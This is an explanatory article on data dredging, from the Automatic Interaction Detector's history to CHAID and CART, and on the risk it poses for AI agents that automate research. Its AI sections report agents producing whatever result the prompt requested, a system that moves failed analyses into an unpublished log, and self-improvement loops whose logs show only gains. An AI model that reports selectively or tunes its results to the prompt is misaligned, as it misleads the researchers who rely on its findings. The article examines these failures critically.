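# Data dredging by AI agents that automate interpretability and safety research

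## What data dredging is and why AI research agents are exposed to it

Data dredging means searching a body of data for patterns and reporting the best ones as if they had been the only ones tested. It is also called data snooping, or p-hacking when the aim is a statistically significant result. The practice is much older than AI. In the 1960s social scientists began to automate the search with a program called the Automatic Interaction Detector, and critics showed that it found patterns in random noise. Today a language model that plans and runs its own experiments often does the searching, and the data are often measurements of how other language models compute an answer or whether a training method makes them safer. For example, Anthropic has set nine agents running its Claude models to work on a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

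### False positives from many tests

A significance test computes a p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a result at least as striking as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%.

Striking results are easy to find by chance when an analyst makes many comparisons. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* gives an example in which patients with severe sepsis were significantly more likely to be alive after 90 days if they were born under Pisces. It adds its own example from a baseball database, where players born in June had been "caught stealing" more often than players born in September, with a p-value of about 1 in 7,600. The analyst did not know what "caught stealing" meant. Twelve birth months make 66 pairs, and the analyst also used days of death, which make another 465. An analyst can compare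 each pair on every statistic in the database, so a one-in-7,600 coincidence is not hard to find.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose there is nothing to find. A test at level *a* (5%, say) still has a probability *a* of a false positive and a probability 1 − *a* of correctly coming up empty. If *k* tests are independent, the chance that all of them come up empty is (1 − *a*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

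$$1-(1-a)^k$$

If there are no real effects and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 40% for ten tests, 64% for 20, and more than 99% for 100. *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for 'omics data* works through the ten-test case. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests must reach 0.25% instead of 5%. This works only if whoever applies the correction knows how many tests were run. That is why *Statistical significance and its critics* blames selective reporting rather than the testing of many claims. An analyst who runs 20 tests and discloses all 20 does not mislead readers.

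Interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, are especially easy to dredge. For example, a drug might help patients under 60 but do nothing for older ones. Thirty variables form 435 pairs, and each pair is a candidate. This is a constant problem in medical subgroup findings. According to *Statistical challenges in the development and evaluation of marker-based clinical tests*, looking for an effect in just four separate subgroups carries a 19% chance of a false positive, even with one outcome and fixed cut-offs.

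### The best of many scores

Machine learning research seldom turns on a yes-or-no test. More often someone tries several methods, gives each a score and keeps the highest. Suppose *k* methods are in truth equally good, and each score is off by random noise with standard deviation *s*. Some method will come out on top, and it will be the one with the luckiest noise. On average its score exceeds its true level by

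$$s \cdot m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. No simple expression gives $m_k$ exactly, but the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts it at about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 2.6 for 150.

On a test of 400 questions, the score of a method with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The highest-scoring of ten such methods will look almost 4 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 6 points better. The bias grows slowly once many methods have been tried, so going from 100 to 150 adds only another third of a point. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the noise and therefore the bias, while cutting the number of methods from 150 to 10 would remove only about two-fifths of the bias.

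These figures are close to a worst case. If all the methods face the same 400 questions, they share some of the luck, and that part cannot help one beat another. Methods also usually differ in quality, which reduces the overestimate of the winner's score, known to statisticians as the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula in which the overestimate is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, where λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. When half the variation is real, the winner's score is still too high by about 70% of the amount above.

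Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, an open-weight Qwen model saw its current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a small set of tasks and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Repeatedly making changes and keeping those that raise a score is called hill-climbing. Hu and Tang also tested the results on 600 tasks that the loop never used. When the loop chose on 16 tasks, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the unused tasks; with 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In the runs where they tested every candidate on the unused tasks, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements, though the loop's own log would have shown only progress.

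### Fresh data, and how it goes stale

A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in one dataset, so it performs worse on new data. For example, a model that has memorised the quirks of 500 patient records predicts well for those patients but badly for new ones. The usual protection is a holdout, which is data kept out of the search and used only to check its result. Machine learning researchers commonly keep two sets besides the training data. They might use a validation set of 1,000 images to choose among ten models, then a test set of another 1,000 to measure only the model they chose.

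The distinction disappears if a program uses the test set to choose among candidates. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) documents such a case in Orcetra, a program that builds machine learning models automatically. Orcetra tried many candidates and reported the highest test-set score among them. On 78% of the datasets, the gap between Orcetra and its best competitor was smaller than the inflation expected from this practice alone. Because more computing time allows more candidates, a program with this defect also appears to benefit from extra computing more than it really does.

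Even a properly separate holdout becomes less reliable when it is reused. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) observe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that in practice people rarely use a holdout only once. They are concerned with adaptive analysis, in which each new question depends on answers already obtained from the same data. For example, an analyst might notice that income predicts voting only in cities, then go back to the same survey to look at cities with high rents. In a classic simulation, the statistician David Freedman kept whichever variables looked significant and then fitted a regression to them on the same data. The regression showed significant relationships where none existed.

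Counting the tests the analyst ran does not fully correct for this, because different answers would have led to different tests. Dwork and colleagues argue that if everything the analyst has learned from the data so far fits into *b* bits, there are at most $2^b$ histories from which the next step could follow, and a guarantee has to hold for every one of them. Ten yes-or-no answers from a holdout allow up to 1,024 histories. This is a worst-case bound, and most analysts do far less damage, but it explains why a holdout can be reused more times if it returns little information. Dwork and colleagues also propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls what the analyst learns from the holdout. When results on the training data and the holdout agree, it confirms only that they agree. When they diverge, it returns the holdout result with noise added.

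### What a research agent does

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an AI agent as a system built on a language model, with a goal and the tools to pursue it. A research agent states a hypothesis, writes and runs the code for an experiment, reads the output, and uses it to form the next hypothesis. It may repeat this cycle hundreds of times. If the data stay the same throughout, the cycle is necessarily adaptive analysis.

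Some agents are explicitly designed to maximize a score. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, generates many candidates, keeps the highest scorers and uses them to generate the next set. In fields such as materials science, Google DeepMind treats the top scorers as leads that someone still has to make and measure in the lab.

Data dredging is an old problem, but AI agents make it easier. A human researcher would need weeks to try 200 analyses, and Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that this bottleneck used to limit the damage. With agents, each additional analysis takes almost no time or effort. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) likewise expect easier exploration to amplify the problem. Fa and Culjak contrast this with programming, where an agent can also try endlessly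 but tests reject programs that don't work. On a fixed dataset, more tries mostly add to the conclusions that the data can be made to support.

They illustrated the point with a US health survey. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no such link. Both agents had to use defensible methods, and each reported the result it was told to find. The first reported a drop of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second reported an effect of practically zero (p = 0.855). The results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the second agent's margin of error included the first agent's estimate. But a reader who saw only one write-up would have come away with a clear answer that depended on the prompt.

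How far this applies to AI research is debatable, because Fa and Culjak have in mind agents that cannot collect new data. An agent that studies a language model can usually get fresh data easily, by writing new test questions or training the model again. The risk is that it doesn't use fresh data, or that it works for weeks against one fixed benchmark.

The agent makes choices at every stage of the research cycle. It chooses the wording of the prompts it gives to the model under study, the metric that turns the model's answers into a number, the random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run), and the subset of the data to look at. Five wordings, three metrics, four seeds and five subsets make 300 versions of one experiment. These versions overlap, so they aren't 300 independent tests, but one of them could still easily look good by chance. The agent also decides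 when to stop, and stopping when the result looks good is a form of selection. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* discusses the classic version, in which a researcher keeps changing the number of cases and testing again.

Finally, the agent decides what to write up. *OmniScientist* (2026), a system that carries out studies and writes papers about them, instructs its agent to count every test it ran, correct for that count, and report a null result if nothing survives the correction. It also instructs the agent to lead with its strongest supported analysis and to move failed or weak ones, even a failed main analysis, into a log that the paper does not mention. The correction is good practice, but readers have to trust the agent's count because the evidence for it is in the log.

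### Looking inside a neural network

Many of the agents' experiments are in interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. A network turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces the next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. Two of the field's objects of study recur in the agents' work.

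A feature is a direction or unit in a network's internal activity that researchers treat as representing one concept, such as the colour blue or refusing a request. A circuit is the subset of the network's components that carries out one task. The best-known example completes repeated sequences, such as by predicting "C" after "A B C A B". A small network can do this with two components. One copies information about each word to the next position, and the other uses that information to find what followed "B" last time.

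Researchers use activation patching to test whether a component matters. They run the model on one input, say "The capital of France is", and replace a single component's activity with its activity on another input, "The capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information about the country. The size of the effect is the model's score on the original run minus its score on the patched run.

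Patching provides stronger evidence than a correlation because it intervenes and measures the effect. But it still involves choices, such as whether to take the replacement from another input, average it over many inputs, or set it to zero. Programs that search for circuits automatically also need a threshold below which they discard a connection, and their results are sensitive to it. Barez and colleagues add that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, which leaves room for more than one plausible circuit. They list cherry-picked examples as a standing problem in the field, and selective reporting of positive results as a risk of automating it.

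### Five questions to ask of a search

The value of a finding from such a search depends on the answers to five questions, which apply to a 1960s survey program as well as to a team of agents in 2026.

1. How large was the search? The number of tries, together with the noise in each score, sets how good the best result would look if there were nothing to find.

2. Did anyone count it? Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, raised this about trading strategies that look excellent on past prices. Analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors cannot tell skill from overfitting.

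3. Who held the fresh data? A holdout in a folder that the agent can open protects much less than one that somebody else keeps and scores.

4. How often did the searcher consult it? A single look at the end gives an honest estimate. A score after every experiment turns the holdout into a validation set, whatever its label.

5. Did the finding survive on it? The size of the drop matters here, and so does the size of the holdout. Hu and Tang found that 64 untouched tasks were enough to remove the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but any single estimate was still off by about 6 points. A gain of 3 points that "holds up" on a set that small has hardly been tested.

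## The Automatic Interaction Detector and what its critics showed

In 1963 James Morgan and John Sonquist of the University of Michigan proposed that a computer should search survey data for interactions. They then built a program to do this, the Automatic Interaction Detector (AID). It grows a tree by dividing a sample into two groups and then dividing those groups again, each time choosing the split that best separates high values of an outcome from low ones. Loh (2014), in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, counts AID as the first published algorithm for growing such trees. Within about a decade researchers in several social sciences were using it, but critics argued that many of its trees reflected chance patterns in the data.

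### Why survey researchers automated the search

The usual tool for survey data was a regression that adds up separate effects. In such a model, a university degree raises pay by the same amount at every age. Norberg (1980), in *Handledning i AID-analys*, a handbook for Statistics Sweden, gives an example where this assumption fails. Older employees earn more than younger ones, but the gap is much wider among graduates. The regression misses that interaction unless the analyst thinks to include it.

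Large samples made the problem more pressing. With thousands of respondents, almost any difference worth looking at is statistically significant, so significance rules out few models. Morgan, Solenberger and Nagara, in *History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs*, describe the task as choosing among a vast number of models, most of them probably wrong in some way. They also had reason to think that crude categories were adequate, because an unpublished memo by the statistician Graham Kalton had shown that, for a variety of distributions, sorting a variable into four or five groups kept well over 90% of its variance.

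Researchers were already cross-tabulating one variable after another until something turned up. *Searching for Structure* (Sonquist, Baker and Morgan, 1973) presents AID as a simulation of that habit, with the strategy stated beforehand and a result that others could reproduce. This was an improvement because a hand search leaves no record of the tables the analyst looked at and dropped, whereas anyone with the data and the settings can work out exactly which splits an AID run considered.

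### How the program divides a sample

AID needs an outcome, such as income, and a set of predictors with a limited number of categories each. If a predictor is ordered, like age group, the program can only cut it at some point along its range, so *n* distinct values allow *n* − 1 splits. If it is unordered, like region, any set of categories can go on one side. With *m* categories that allows

$$2^{m-1}-1$$

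splits. Each category can go left or right, which makes $2^m$ arrangements, but every arrangement has a mirror image and one side can't be empty. Eight categories therefore allow 7 splits if they are ordered and 127 if they are not.

The program scores each split by how much it reduces the squared error. Before the split, the best single guess for everybody is the sample mean, and the total squared error is the sum of the squared differences from it. After the split, each group has its own mean. For groups A and B of sizes $n_A$ and $n_B$, the error falls by

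$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,(\bar y_A-\bar y_B)^2$$

This quantity is called the between-group sum of squares. It is large when the two means are far apart, and also when the groups are similar in size. The procedure is then:

1. Find the best split on each predictor.
2. Take the best of those, and make the split if it passes the stopping rules.
3. Go to the undivided group with the most remaining squared error and search again there, with all the predictors back in play.
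4. Stop when no group has an acceptable split left.

The main stopping rule is that each split must remove at least a set percentage of the squared error in the original sample. The user chooses this percentage in advance and can also cap the number of splits and set a minimum group size.

Norberg describes a run of the Automatic Interaction Detector on a 1977 survey of Swedish day-care centres. The outcome was the share of agreed attendance that each of 5,953 children missed through illness, which averaged 10.4%. The five predictors were age, housing, region, how the child travelled to the centre, and the number of children per member of staff. A split had to explain at least 0.3% of the total variation in the outcome.

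The first split separated the younger children, who missed 15.9%, from the older ones, who missed 8.5%. It explained 6.6% of the squared error. The next two splits also used age, though region would have explained nearly as much in one case and mode of travel in the other. The program then split the four- and five-year-olds by region, with absence 3.7 percentage points higher in the big cities. Finally, it split the two- and three-year-olds by mode of travel, the big-city four- and five-year-olds by staffing, and the one-year-olds by region. Every split after the first explained less than 1% of the squared error.

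For unordered predictors, AID sorted the categories by their average outcome and checked only the splits along that order, because the best split is always one of them. With eight categories, this means computing 7 splits instead of 127. This saves computation but doesn't make a spurious split less likely, because the selected split is still the best of all 127.

### What the program finds in pure noise

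Suppose 1,000 respondents have incomes that are random numbers. Ten predictors, unrelated to income or to each other, each divide the respondents into eight unordered categories of 125 people. The program can choose among 10 × 127 = 1,270 first splits.

The total squared error is about 1,000 when measured in units of the variance of a single income. A split chosen before seeing the data would reduce this total by a random amount that follows a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom. That distribution has a mean of 1, so the split would explain about 0.1% of the variation on average.

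The best split found by searching does much better:

1. For one predictor, the sum of squares between all eight category means follows a chi-squared distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, so it averages 7 units.
2. A split into two groups captures only part of this. The best split of *m* random means captures roughly $2m/\pi$ units on average, which is 5.1 for eight categories, or 73% of the 7.
3. Ten predictors give ten draws from the chi-squared distribution. The largest of ten averages 13.7.
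4. Taking 73% of 13.7 gives 10.0 units, or 1.0% of the total.

The search therefore makes noise look about ten times as informative as a split chosen in advance would. If the analyst tests the winning split as though it were the only one tried, the p-value is about 0.0016, but the best of the 1,270 splits would do at least this well in over 40% of datasets that contain only noise.

Ordering the categories helps, because the ten predictors then allow only 70 first splits. But even with random numbers, the best split explains about two-thirds of 1% of the variance on average, with a nominal p-value near 0.01, which is low enough to publish.

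The tree also keeps growing, because the gain from a noise split hardly depends on the size of the group. A smaller group has less squared error to remove, but its means vary more by chance. In a group of 500, the best split again gains close to 10 units, or about 1% of the original total. Ten such splits would appear to explain almost a tenth of the variation in random numbers.

Whether the threshold prevents this depends on the sample size. The University of Michigan's *Search User Guide*, the manual for AID's successor, lists a default minimum gain of 0.8%. With 1,000 cases, the noise in this example would pass that threshold at the first split about three times in four. The day-care survey had 5,953 cases, so 10 units were only 0.17% of the total, and Norberg's threshold of 0.3% would usually have kept noise out. The smallest split it allowed was worth about 18 units. The margin is thinner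 than this suggests because the survey weighted some children more heavily than others, but most of those seven splits probably reflect real differences.

The Automatic Interaction Detector does not work on small samples. Norberg mentions a published application with 70 observations and ten predictors, which had been harshly criticized. If its predictors had resembled those in the example, the first split alone would have explained about 14% of the variance in an outcome that was pure noise.

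### Overfitting and the missing significance test

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued against AID in his 1972 article *Alchemy in the Behavioral Sciences*. According to Loh, Einhorn's simulations showed that AID can severely overfit. *The use of classification and regression trees in clinical epidemiology* (Marshall, 2001) explains that Einhorn called several methods alchemical, including AID, which could "make sense out of noise" because it imposes no particular form on the relationship. A straight-line regression with ten predictors has eleven numbers to adjust. An AID tree can put any categories on either side of any split, and choose again in every branch, so it has far more ways to fit chance patterns.

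Bishop and colleagues objected in 1975 that AID ignores sampling variability. The tree reports group means as if another sample from the same population would have produced the same groups. The statistician George Barnard had been blunter in 1974, calling AID a procedure that "guarantees to get significance out of any data whatsoever". His claim is too strong for a big survey with a sensible threshold. But the threshold is a percentage of variation, and the program did not tell users what percentage to expect by chance alone with their sample size and predictors.

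Statisticians began to study how to test AID's splits for significance only in the mid-1970s. Twelve years after the method was proposed, Kass (1975) obtained critical values for a special case in *Significance Testing in Automatic Interaction Detection (A.I.D.)*. Norberg describes the available methods as laborious and points out that even if every split in a tree is significant, a new sample could give a different tree, because other variables or groupings might have been significant too.

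The search also favours predictors that can be split in more ways. In the noise example, an unordered predictor with eight categories gains 5.1 units on average from its best split, while a yes-or-no predictor has only one possible split and gains 1. The search will therefore usually choose the first over the second, though neither is related to the outcome. Loh traces this bias to the greedy search, which takes the best split available at each step. Norberg advised keeping the number of categories low and giving every predictor a similar chance beforehand.

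The later manual concedes that the p-value of a split is "clearly understated" after so much searching, and at one point recommends the significance level as a stopping rule "however fraudulent". It still rejects the Bonferroni correction, on the grounds that the alternative splits overlap and Bonferroni would vastly overcorrect.

The objection is partly right. In the noise example, the Bonferroni correction multiplies 0.0016 by 1,270, but the factor that gives the true probability is closer to 275. For a single ordered predictor with eight categories, the overcorrection is mild, a factor of 7 where somewhat over 5 would be enough. The manual's alternative is no correction, a factor of 1, which is much further from the truth in both cases. The manual does advise against unordered predictors with more than three or four categories, which removes the worst of the problem, but it doesn't mention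 correcting for the number of predictors.

### Variables that hide one another

Even with unlimited data, an AID tree can mislead about which variables matter. Peter Doyle pointed out in 1973 that if two or more predictors are highly correlated, at most one of them may appear in the tree, a problem known as masking. Suppose income and education both predict saving, and education does so slightly better in this sample. The program splits on education, much of the income difference disappears within the two resulting groups, and the program may never split on income. A reader of the tree would conclude that education matters and income doesn't, although a slightly different sample could have reversed them.

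The day-care tree splits two- and three-year-olds by how they travelled, but housing or region would have divided them almost as well. Children who came by car were ill less often than those who walked or took public transport, which could suggest that children catch infections on the bus. Norberg calls the idea that travel is the most important factor very vague. The near-ties are shown in the tables of rejected splits but not in the printed tree, and Norberg warns that a publication with only the tree withholds much of the analysis from its readers.

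Morgan and colleagues were less concerned, because in their experience the second of two correlated predictors frequently still has some effect after the first split. They added that one can safely conclude a predictor is not effective if it has no effect overall or in any subgroup. This rule is better than judging variables by whether they appear in the tree, since a masked variable would usually show an effect in the full sample before the first split. But it requires checking the tables that report these effects, and it can still fail if two variables matter only in combination.

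AID can miss an interaction when another variable has a stronger individual correlation with the outcome. Norberg constructed 32 cases in which two variables together determine the outcome exactly, while a third has the strongest correlation with it on its own. AID split on the third variable first. After three splits it had explained 53% of the variation, and the interaction was hard to see. An optional version that chose the first split by looking ahead to the next two found the right pair and explained 100%. On real survey data, this option took a lot of computing time. Morgan and colleagues later dropped it from their own program because they had never found an interaction that needed it. Such interactions may be rare in practice, but the only evidence they had for this was their own searches.

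Doyle returned to the subject in 1975 with Ian Fenwick in *The Pitfalls of AID Analysis*. They warned market researchers, who had taken up the program, against misusing it and said its results needed to be validated. Judging by Norberg's later summary, misuse usually meant samples that were too small, trees published without an explanation, and readers who uncritically took the trees as proof. The handbook's rule of thumb is at least 1,000 observations.

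### Swedish migration history

The argument reached historians through a study of who moved in nineteenth-century Sweden. In *Background variables of population mobility* (1974), Åkerman, Cassel and Johansson, a historian, a statistician and an educationist, presented AID as a way to find which characteristics went with migration. The Swedish version had appeared in 1971. By the mid-1970s, dissertations on literacy and on emigration to North America were using their approach. Bo Gullberg's *AID Analysis and migration history* (1976) challenged this use of AID, concentrating on the 1974 article.

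A tree built from historical registers is harder to check than one built from a survey, because a survey researcher can interview another thousand people but nobody can draw a second sample of the 1880s. Svalestuen (1977), in *Five Local Studies of Nordic Emigration and Migration*, reports, for example, that Kjell Söderberg used AID to analyse who moved within the parish of Alfta, in the north of Sweden, who left for other parts of the country and who emigrated between 1871 and 1890. The parish had between 4,500 and 5,100 inhabitants, and 623 people emigrated in that period, more than half of them in 1881–85.

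The registers cover everyone, so a description of Alfta has no sampling error. An explanation of why people migrated must still allow for chance, because events in one parish in one decade are partly accidental, just as a sample is. The number of emigrants was also small. Norberg later advised against using AID on a yes-or-no outcome if either answer covers fewer than 20% of cases. If Söderberg's outcome was simply whether a parishioner emigrated, 623 people out of a population of that size would fall below this limit.

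Historians could have withheld some of the parishioners from the search, or tested the tree on another parish. Söderberg's project had chosen five districts to compare, one in each Nordic country, but as Svalestuen explains, its members soon realised they could not make the districts closely comparable. Danish and Norwegian church registers were too incomplete for a full study of internal migration. Finland's were good enough, and the Finnish parish of Toholampi was the natural place to check a finding from Alfta. Söderberg had used the clergy's examination lists to compare how well migrants and non-migrants could read. The project planned the same comparison for Toholampi but gave it up because the sources were inadequate.

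Researchers continued to report such work after the critique. Svalestuen included the Alfta study in a survey of the project's results a year later.

### What AID's authors replied

Morgan and Frank Andrews answered Einhorn in 1973 in a short comment in the same journal. Morgan and colleagues defend the method more fully in their later history. They say that programs of this kind are "not mindless ransacking", since the user has to specify the variables and the procedure in advance. They accept that the last few splits may easily be idiosyncratic unless the user withholds a representative sample for testing, but they maintain that the first splits are extremely reliable.

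Specifying the procedure in advance makes a search reproducible but no smaller. If someone announces 1,270 splits beforehand and reports the best one, it is still the best of 1,270. Users also usually did more than one run. They could force the first split, rank the predictors, demand symmetrical branches or change the threshold, and Norberg encouraged them to twist and turn the data like this to get ideas. That is reasonable advice for exploration, but it means that the number of runs behind a published tree was unknown, even though the number of splits in each run was known exactly. Each run did cost money, though. Statistics Sweden paid 480 kronor for the day-care analysis, which took 78 seconds of computing time.

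The claim about early and late splits is better supported, because the gain from a real difference shrinks in proportion to the group's size, while the gain from noise stays at about 10 units. If a real characteristic divides a group of 1,000 in half, and the halves differ by half a standard deviation, the correct split gains about 62 units, well above the noise. In a group of 100 it gains about 6, and an irrelevant variable will often gain more. The first splits in a large survey are therefore likely to reflect something real. "Extremely reliable" is still an overstatement, because masking can affect even the first split, and in a small sample that split may be noise.

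Morgan and colleagues illustrate their program with the hourly earnings of 5,235 American heads of household. The first split, which nobody would doubt, is between college graduates, who earned $19.48 on average, and everyone else, who earned $10.81. The eighth and ninth splits are the last. Among married male graduates in their thirties, those living outside the state they grew up in earned $25.30, against $16.86 for those who had stayed. Among married men aged 35 and over with some college education but no degree, those in or near a city of 25,000 or more earned $17.83, against $12.82 for the rest.

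These last two splits gained about 8% and 4% as much as the first one, and they divide groups of 329 and 412 people. Yet the article concludes from them that graduates need to move to a different state and that the rest need to be in or near a large city. The same article describes such late splits as possibly idiosyncratic, and it reports no withheld sample for these two. The differences may be real. For instance, graduates who move for a well-paid job would produce the first one, but in that case moving wouldn't raise anyone else's pay. AID's own developers drew career advice from late splits, which helps explain how less careful users got into trouble.

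### How far the critics discredited AID

Statisticians showed little interest in AID at first, as Loh notes, and the criticism of the 1970s gave them reasons to avoid it. Many other people kept using it. Marshall, who has many objections to trees, writes that the method "took hold" regardless. Hawkins and Kass (1982), in *Automatic Interaction Detection*, treated AID as a family of methods and thought its other uses overshadowed the detection of interactions. AID's authors revised the program repeatedly and renamed it Search. They announced another enhanced version in the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets (2002) and said the program had been widely used.

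Statistics Sweden's policy allowed some cautious uses of AID. Norberg accepted it for generating hypotheses, which someone would then have to test on new data, and notes that AID's creators had intended this second step. He wanted AID trees kept out of the office's regular publications. The office also used AID in its household budget survey to sort households into groups with similar response rates, so that it could correct for those that didn't answer. A spurious split there only makes the grouping slightly less efficient, and nobody mistakes it for a discovery about households.

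It is therefore fair to call AID "discredited" for one use, which was presenting a tree as a finding when the only evidence for it was the data that had produced it. Einhorn's simulations and the arithmetic of 1,270 splits largely undermine that use. They don't show that the splits were generally false, and in samples of several thousand the early ones mostly weren't. AID's greedy search also survived in CART, the 1984 method that revived interest in trees. CHAID, which Kass published in 1980, added the Bonferroni correction that AID had lacked.

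## How tree methods were repaired after AID

The statisticians who repaired the Automatic Interaction Detector (AID) kept its automatic search but changed the criteria for accepting splits. Some repairs correct for the number of splits the program could have made, which is possible only if those splits can be counted. Others check the result on data that the search did not use. This works for a search of any size but leaves less data for the search.

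### Correcting for the groupings in CHAID

Kass built significance testing into CHAID (Chi-squared Automatic Interaction Detector), his 1980 offshoot of AID. The program splits on the most significant predictor, whereas AID used the one that explained the most variation. It can also divide a group into more than two parts at once. It treats each predictor as follows:

1. Put every category in a group of its own. An ordered predictor such as age starts as ten intervals.
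2. Find the two groups whose outcomes differ least, and merge them if the difference is not significant. For an ordered predictor, only neighbours can merge.
3. Repeat until the remaining groups all differ significantly, checking along the way whether any merged group should come apart again.
4. Test the merged predictor against the outcome, and multiply the p-value by the number of ways the categories could have formed that many groups.

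CHAID then splits on the predictor with the smallest adjusted p-value, if that p-value is below the chosen significance level, and repeats the process within each new group.

Suppose it has merged five regions into three groups. One possibility is a group of three regions and two regions on their own. There are 10 ways to choose the three. The other possibility is two pairs and a single region. There are 5 choices for the single region and 3 ways to pair up the other four, which makes 15. The multiplier is therefore 25, so a p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.025 and stays significant, while 0.004 becomes 0.1 and does not. Five age groups would have a multiplier of only 6, because forming three groups means placing two cuts in the four gaps between neighbours. In general, *c* categories can form *r* groups in

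$$\binom{c-1}{r-1}\quad\text{or}\quad\sum_{i=0}^{r-1}(-1)^i\frac{(r-i)^c}{i!\,(r-i)!}$$

ways, where the first formula is for ordered predictors and the second for unordered ones.

In the earlier example of random incomes and ten meaningless eight-category predictors, AID's typical first split had a nominal p-value of 0.0016. CHAID multiplies this by 127, the number of ways to divide eight unordered categories into two groups. The result is 0.20, so CHAID would reject the split. However, the multiplier doesn't account for the choice among ten predictors. If all splits were two-way, CHAID would still make a false first split in roughly 15% of such datasets. The multiplier is also too strict for each single predictor, because the 127 groupings overlap and a multiplier of about 40 would be enough. CHAID can therefore miss real differences in predictors with many unordered categories.

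The multiplier also has to match the search that the program does. Ritschard (2011), in *CHAID and Earlier supervised Tree Methods*, explains how Kass's original differs from the 1991 extension that current software uses. The extension keeps merging until only two groups are left and then returns to the best stage. This search is longer, so it needs a larger correction.

### Growing and pruning in CART

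Leo Breiman and three colleagues published CART (Classification and Regression Trees) in 1984. CART grows a tree that is deliberately too large and then uses left-out data to decide how far to prune it, rather than testing splits for significance.

The tree's error on the data that produced it is no guide to the right size, because, as Penn State's course notes point out, that error always favours bigger trees. CART therefore adds a penalty for size. Therneau and Atkinson (2019), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, give the cost of a tree *T* as

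$$R_\alpha(T)=R(T)+\alpha|T|$$

where *R*(*T*) is its error, |*T*| is the number of final groups, and α is the price of each group. Suppose a full tree has four groups and CART considers pruning it to three, two or one:

| Final groups | Error | Cost if α = 1 | Cost if α = 3 | Cost if α = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no split) | 100 | 101 | 103 | 111 |
| 2 | 90 | 92 | 96 | 112 |
| 3 | 88 | 91 | 97 | 121 |
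| 4 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 99.5 | 131.5 |

The best tree has three groups when the penalty per split is 1, two when it is 3 and only one when it is 11. As the penalty rises, the best tree loses branches and never regains them, so CART only has to compare a short series of nested trees. AID's threshold was also a penalty per split, but the user had to guess it, and the program stopped at the first split that was too weak. CART evaluates whole branches, so it can keep a weak split if there are strong ones below it.

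CART chooses α by cross-validation, which reuses one dataset as if parts of it were new:

1. Grow and prune a tree on all the data to find the ranges of α that give different trees, and take one typical value from each range.
2. Divide the data at random into ten parts.
3. Set one part aside, grow a new tree on the other nine, prune it at each value of α, and measure how well each version predicts the part set aside.
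4. Do the same for each of the other parts, and add up the errors.
5. Take the α with the lowest total error, and prune the original tree with it.

CART therefore uses each person's outcome to test only trees it grew without that person's data. A split that fit nine parts of the data by chance usually fails on the tenth. Several values of α often give almost the same error, so many users choose the simplest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

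This works well against noise. Therneau and Atkinson repeat an example by CART's developers in which a faulty display shows a digit with seven lights, each correct 90% of the time, surrounded by 17 lights that go on and off at random. From 200 readings, CART produced a pruned tree with ten splits, all on the seven lights that show the digit. Loh and Zhou ran a harsher test on COVID data. They shuffled only the outcomes, 1,000 times, so that any relationship with the predictors was accidental. RPART, a free version of CART, returned a tree with no splits every time.

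Cross-validation protects only the steps that the program repeats each time it sets aside part of the data. If an analyst first uses all the data to pick the ten most promising of 1,000 predictors and then cross-validates a tree on those ten, the data set aside have already influenced the choice of predictors. The estimated error will be too low, even though the program ran the cross-validation correctly.

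CART also helps with masking, where one of two correlated predictors keeps the other out of the tree. For every split, it looks for surrogate splits, which use another variable to divide the cases in nearly the same way. Their main purpose is to place cases with missing values. In Therneau and Atkinson's example of 146 prostate cancer patients, the first split is on tumour grade. A split on the Gleason score, another grading of the tumour, sends 126 of the patients the same way, compared with 85 if every patient were sent to the larger side. The Gleason score doesn't appear in the printed tree, but RPART's list of important variables includes it because of its role as a surrogate. Readers can see from the list that the two gradings are close substitutes, but not which of them matters.

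### Choosing the variable before the split

Pruning does not remove AID's bias toward predictors that it can split in many ways. If the data are pure noise, pruning by cross-validation would usually remove the split this bias produces. But if several predictors partly capture a real pattern, the tree is more likely than it should be to use the one that can be split in the most ways.

Loh compared several programs on the 1987 salaries of 263 baseball players. Two of the 22 predictors were the player's team at the end of 1986 and at the start of 1987, each with 24 categories and so more than eight million possible splits. RPART tended to split on them. Some clubs may pay better, but even if team had no effect on salary, its best split would appear to explain almost 6% of the variation in a sample this small, compared with 0.4% for a meaningless yes-or-no predictor.

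According to *Improving the precision of classification trees* (2010), Peter Doyle was apparently the first to point out this bias, in 1973. Solutions began to appear only about 25 years later. AID and CART choose a variable and its split together, whereas the newer methods first choose a variable, using a test that accounts for its number of categories, and then look for the best split on it.

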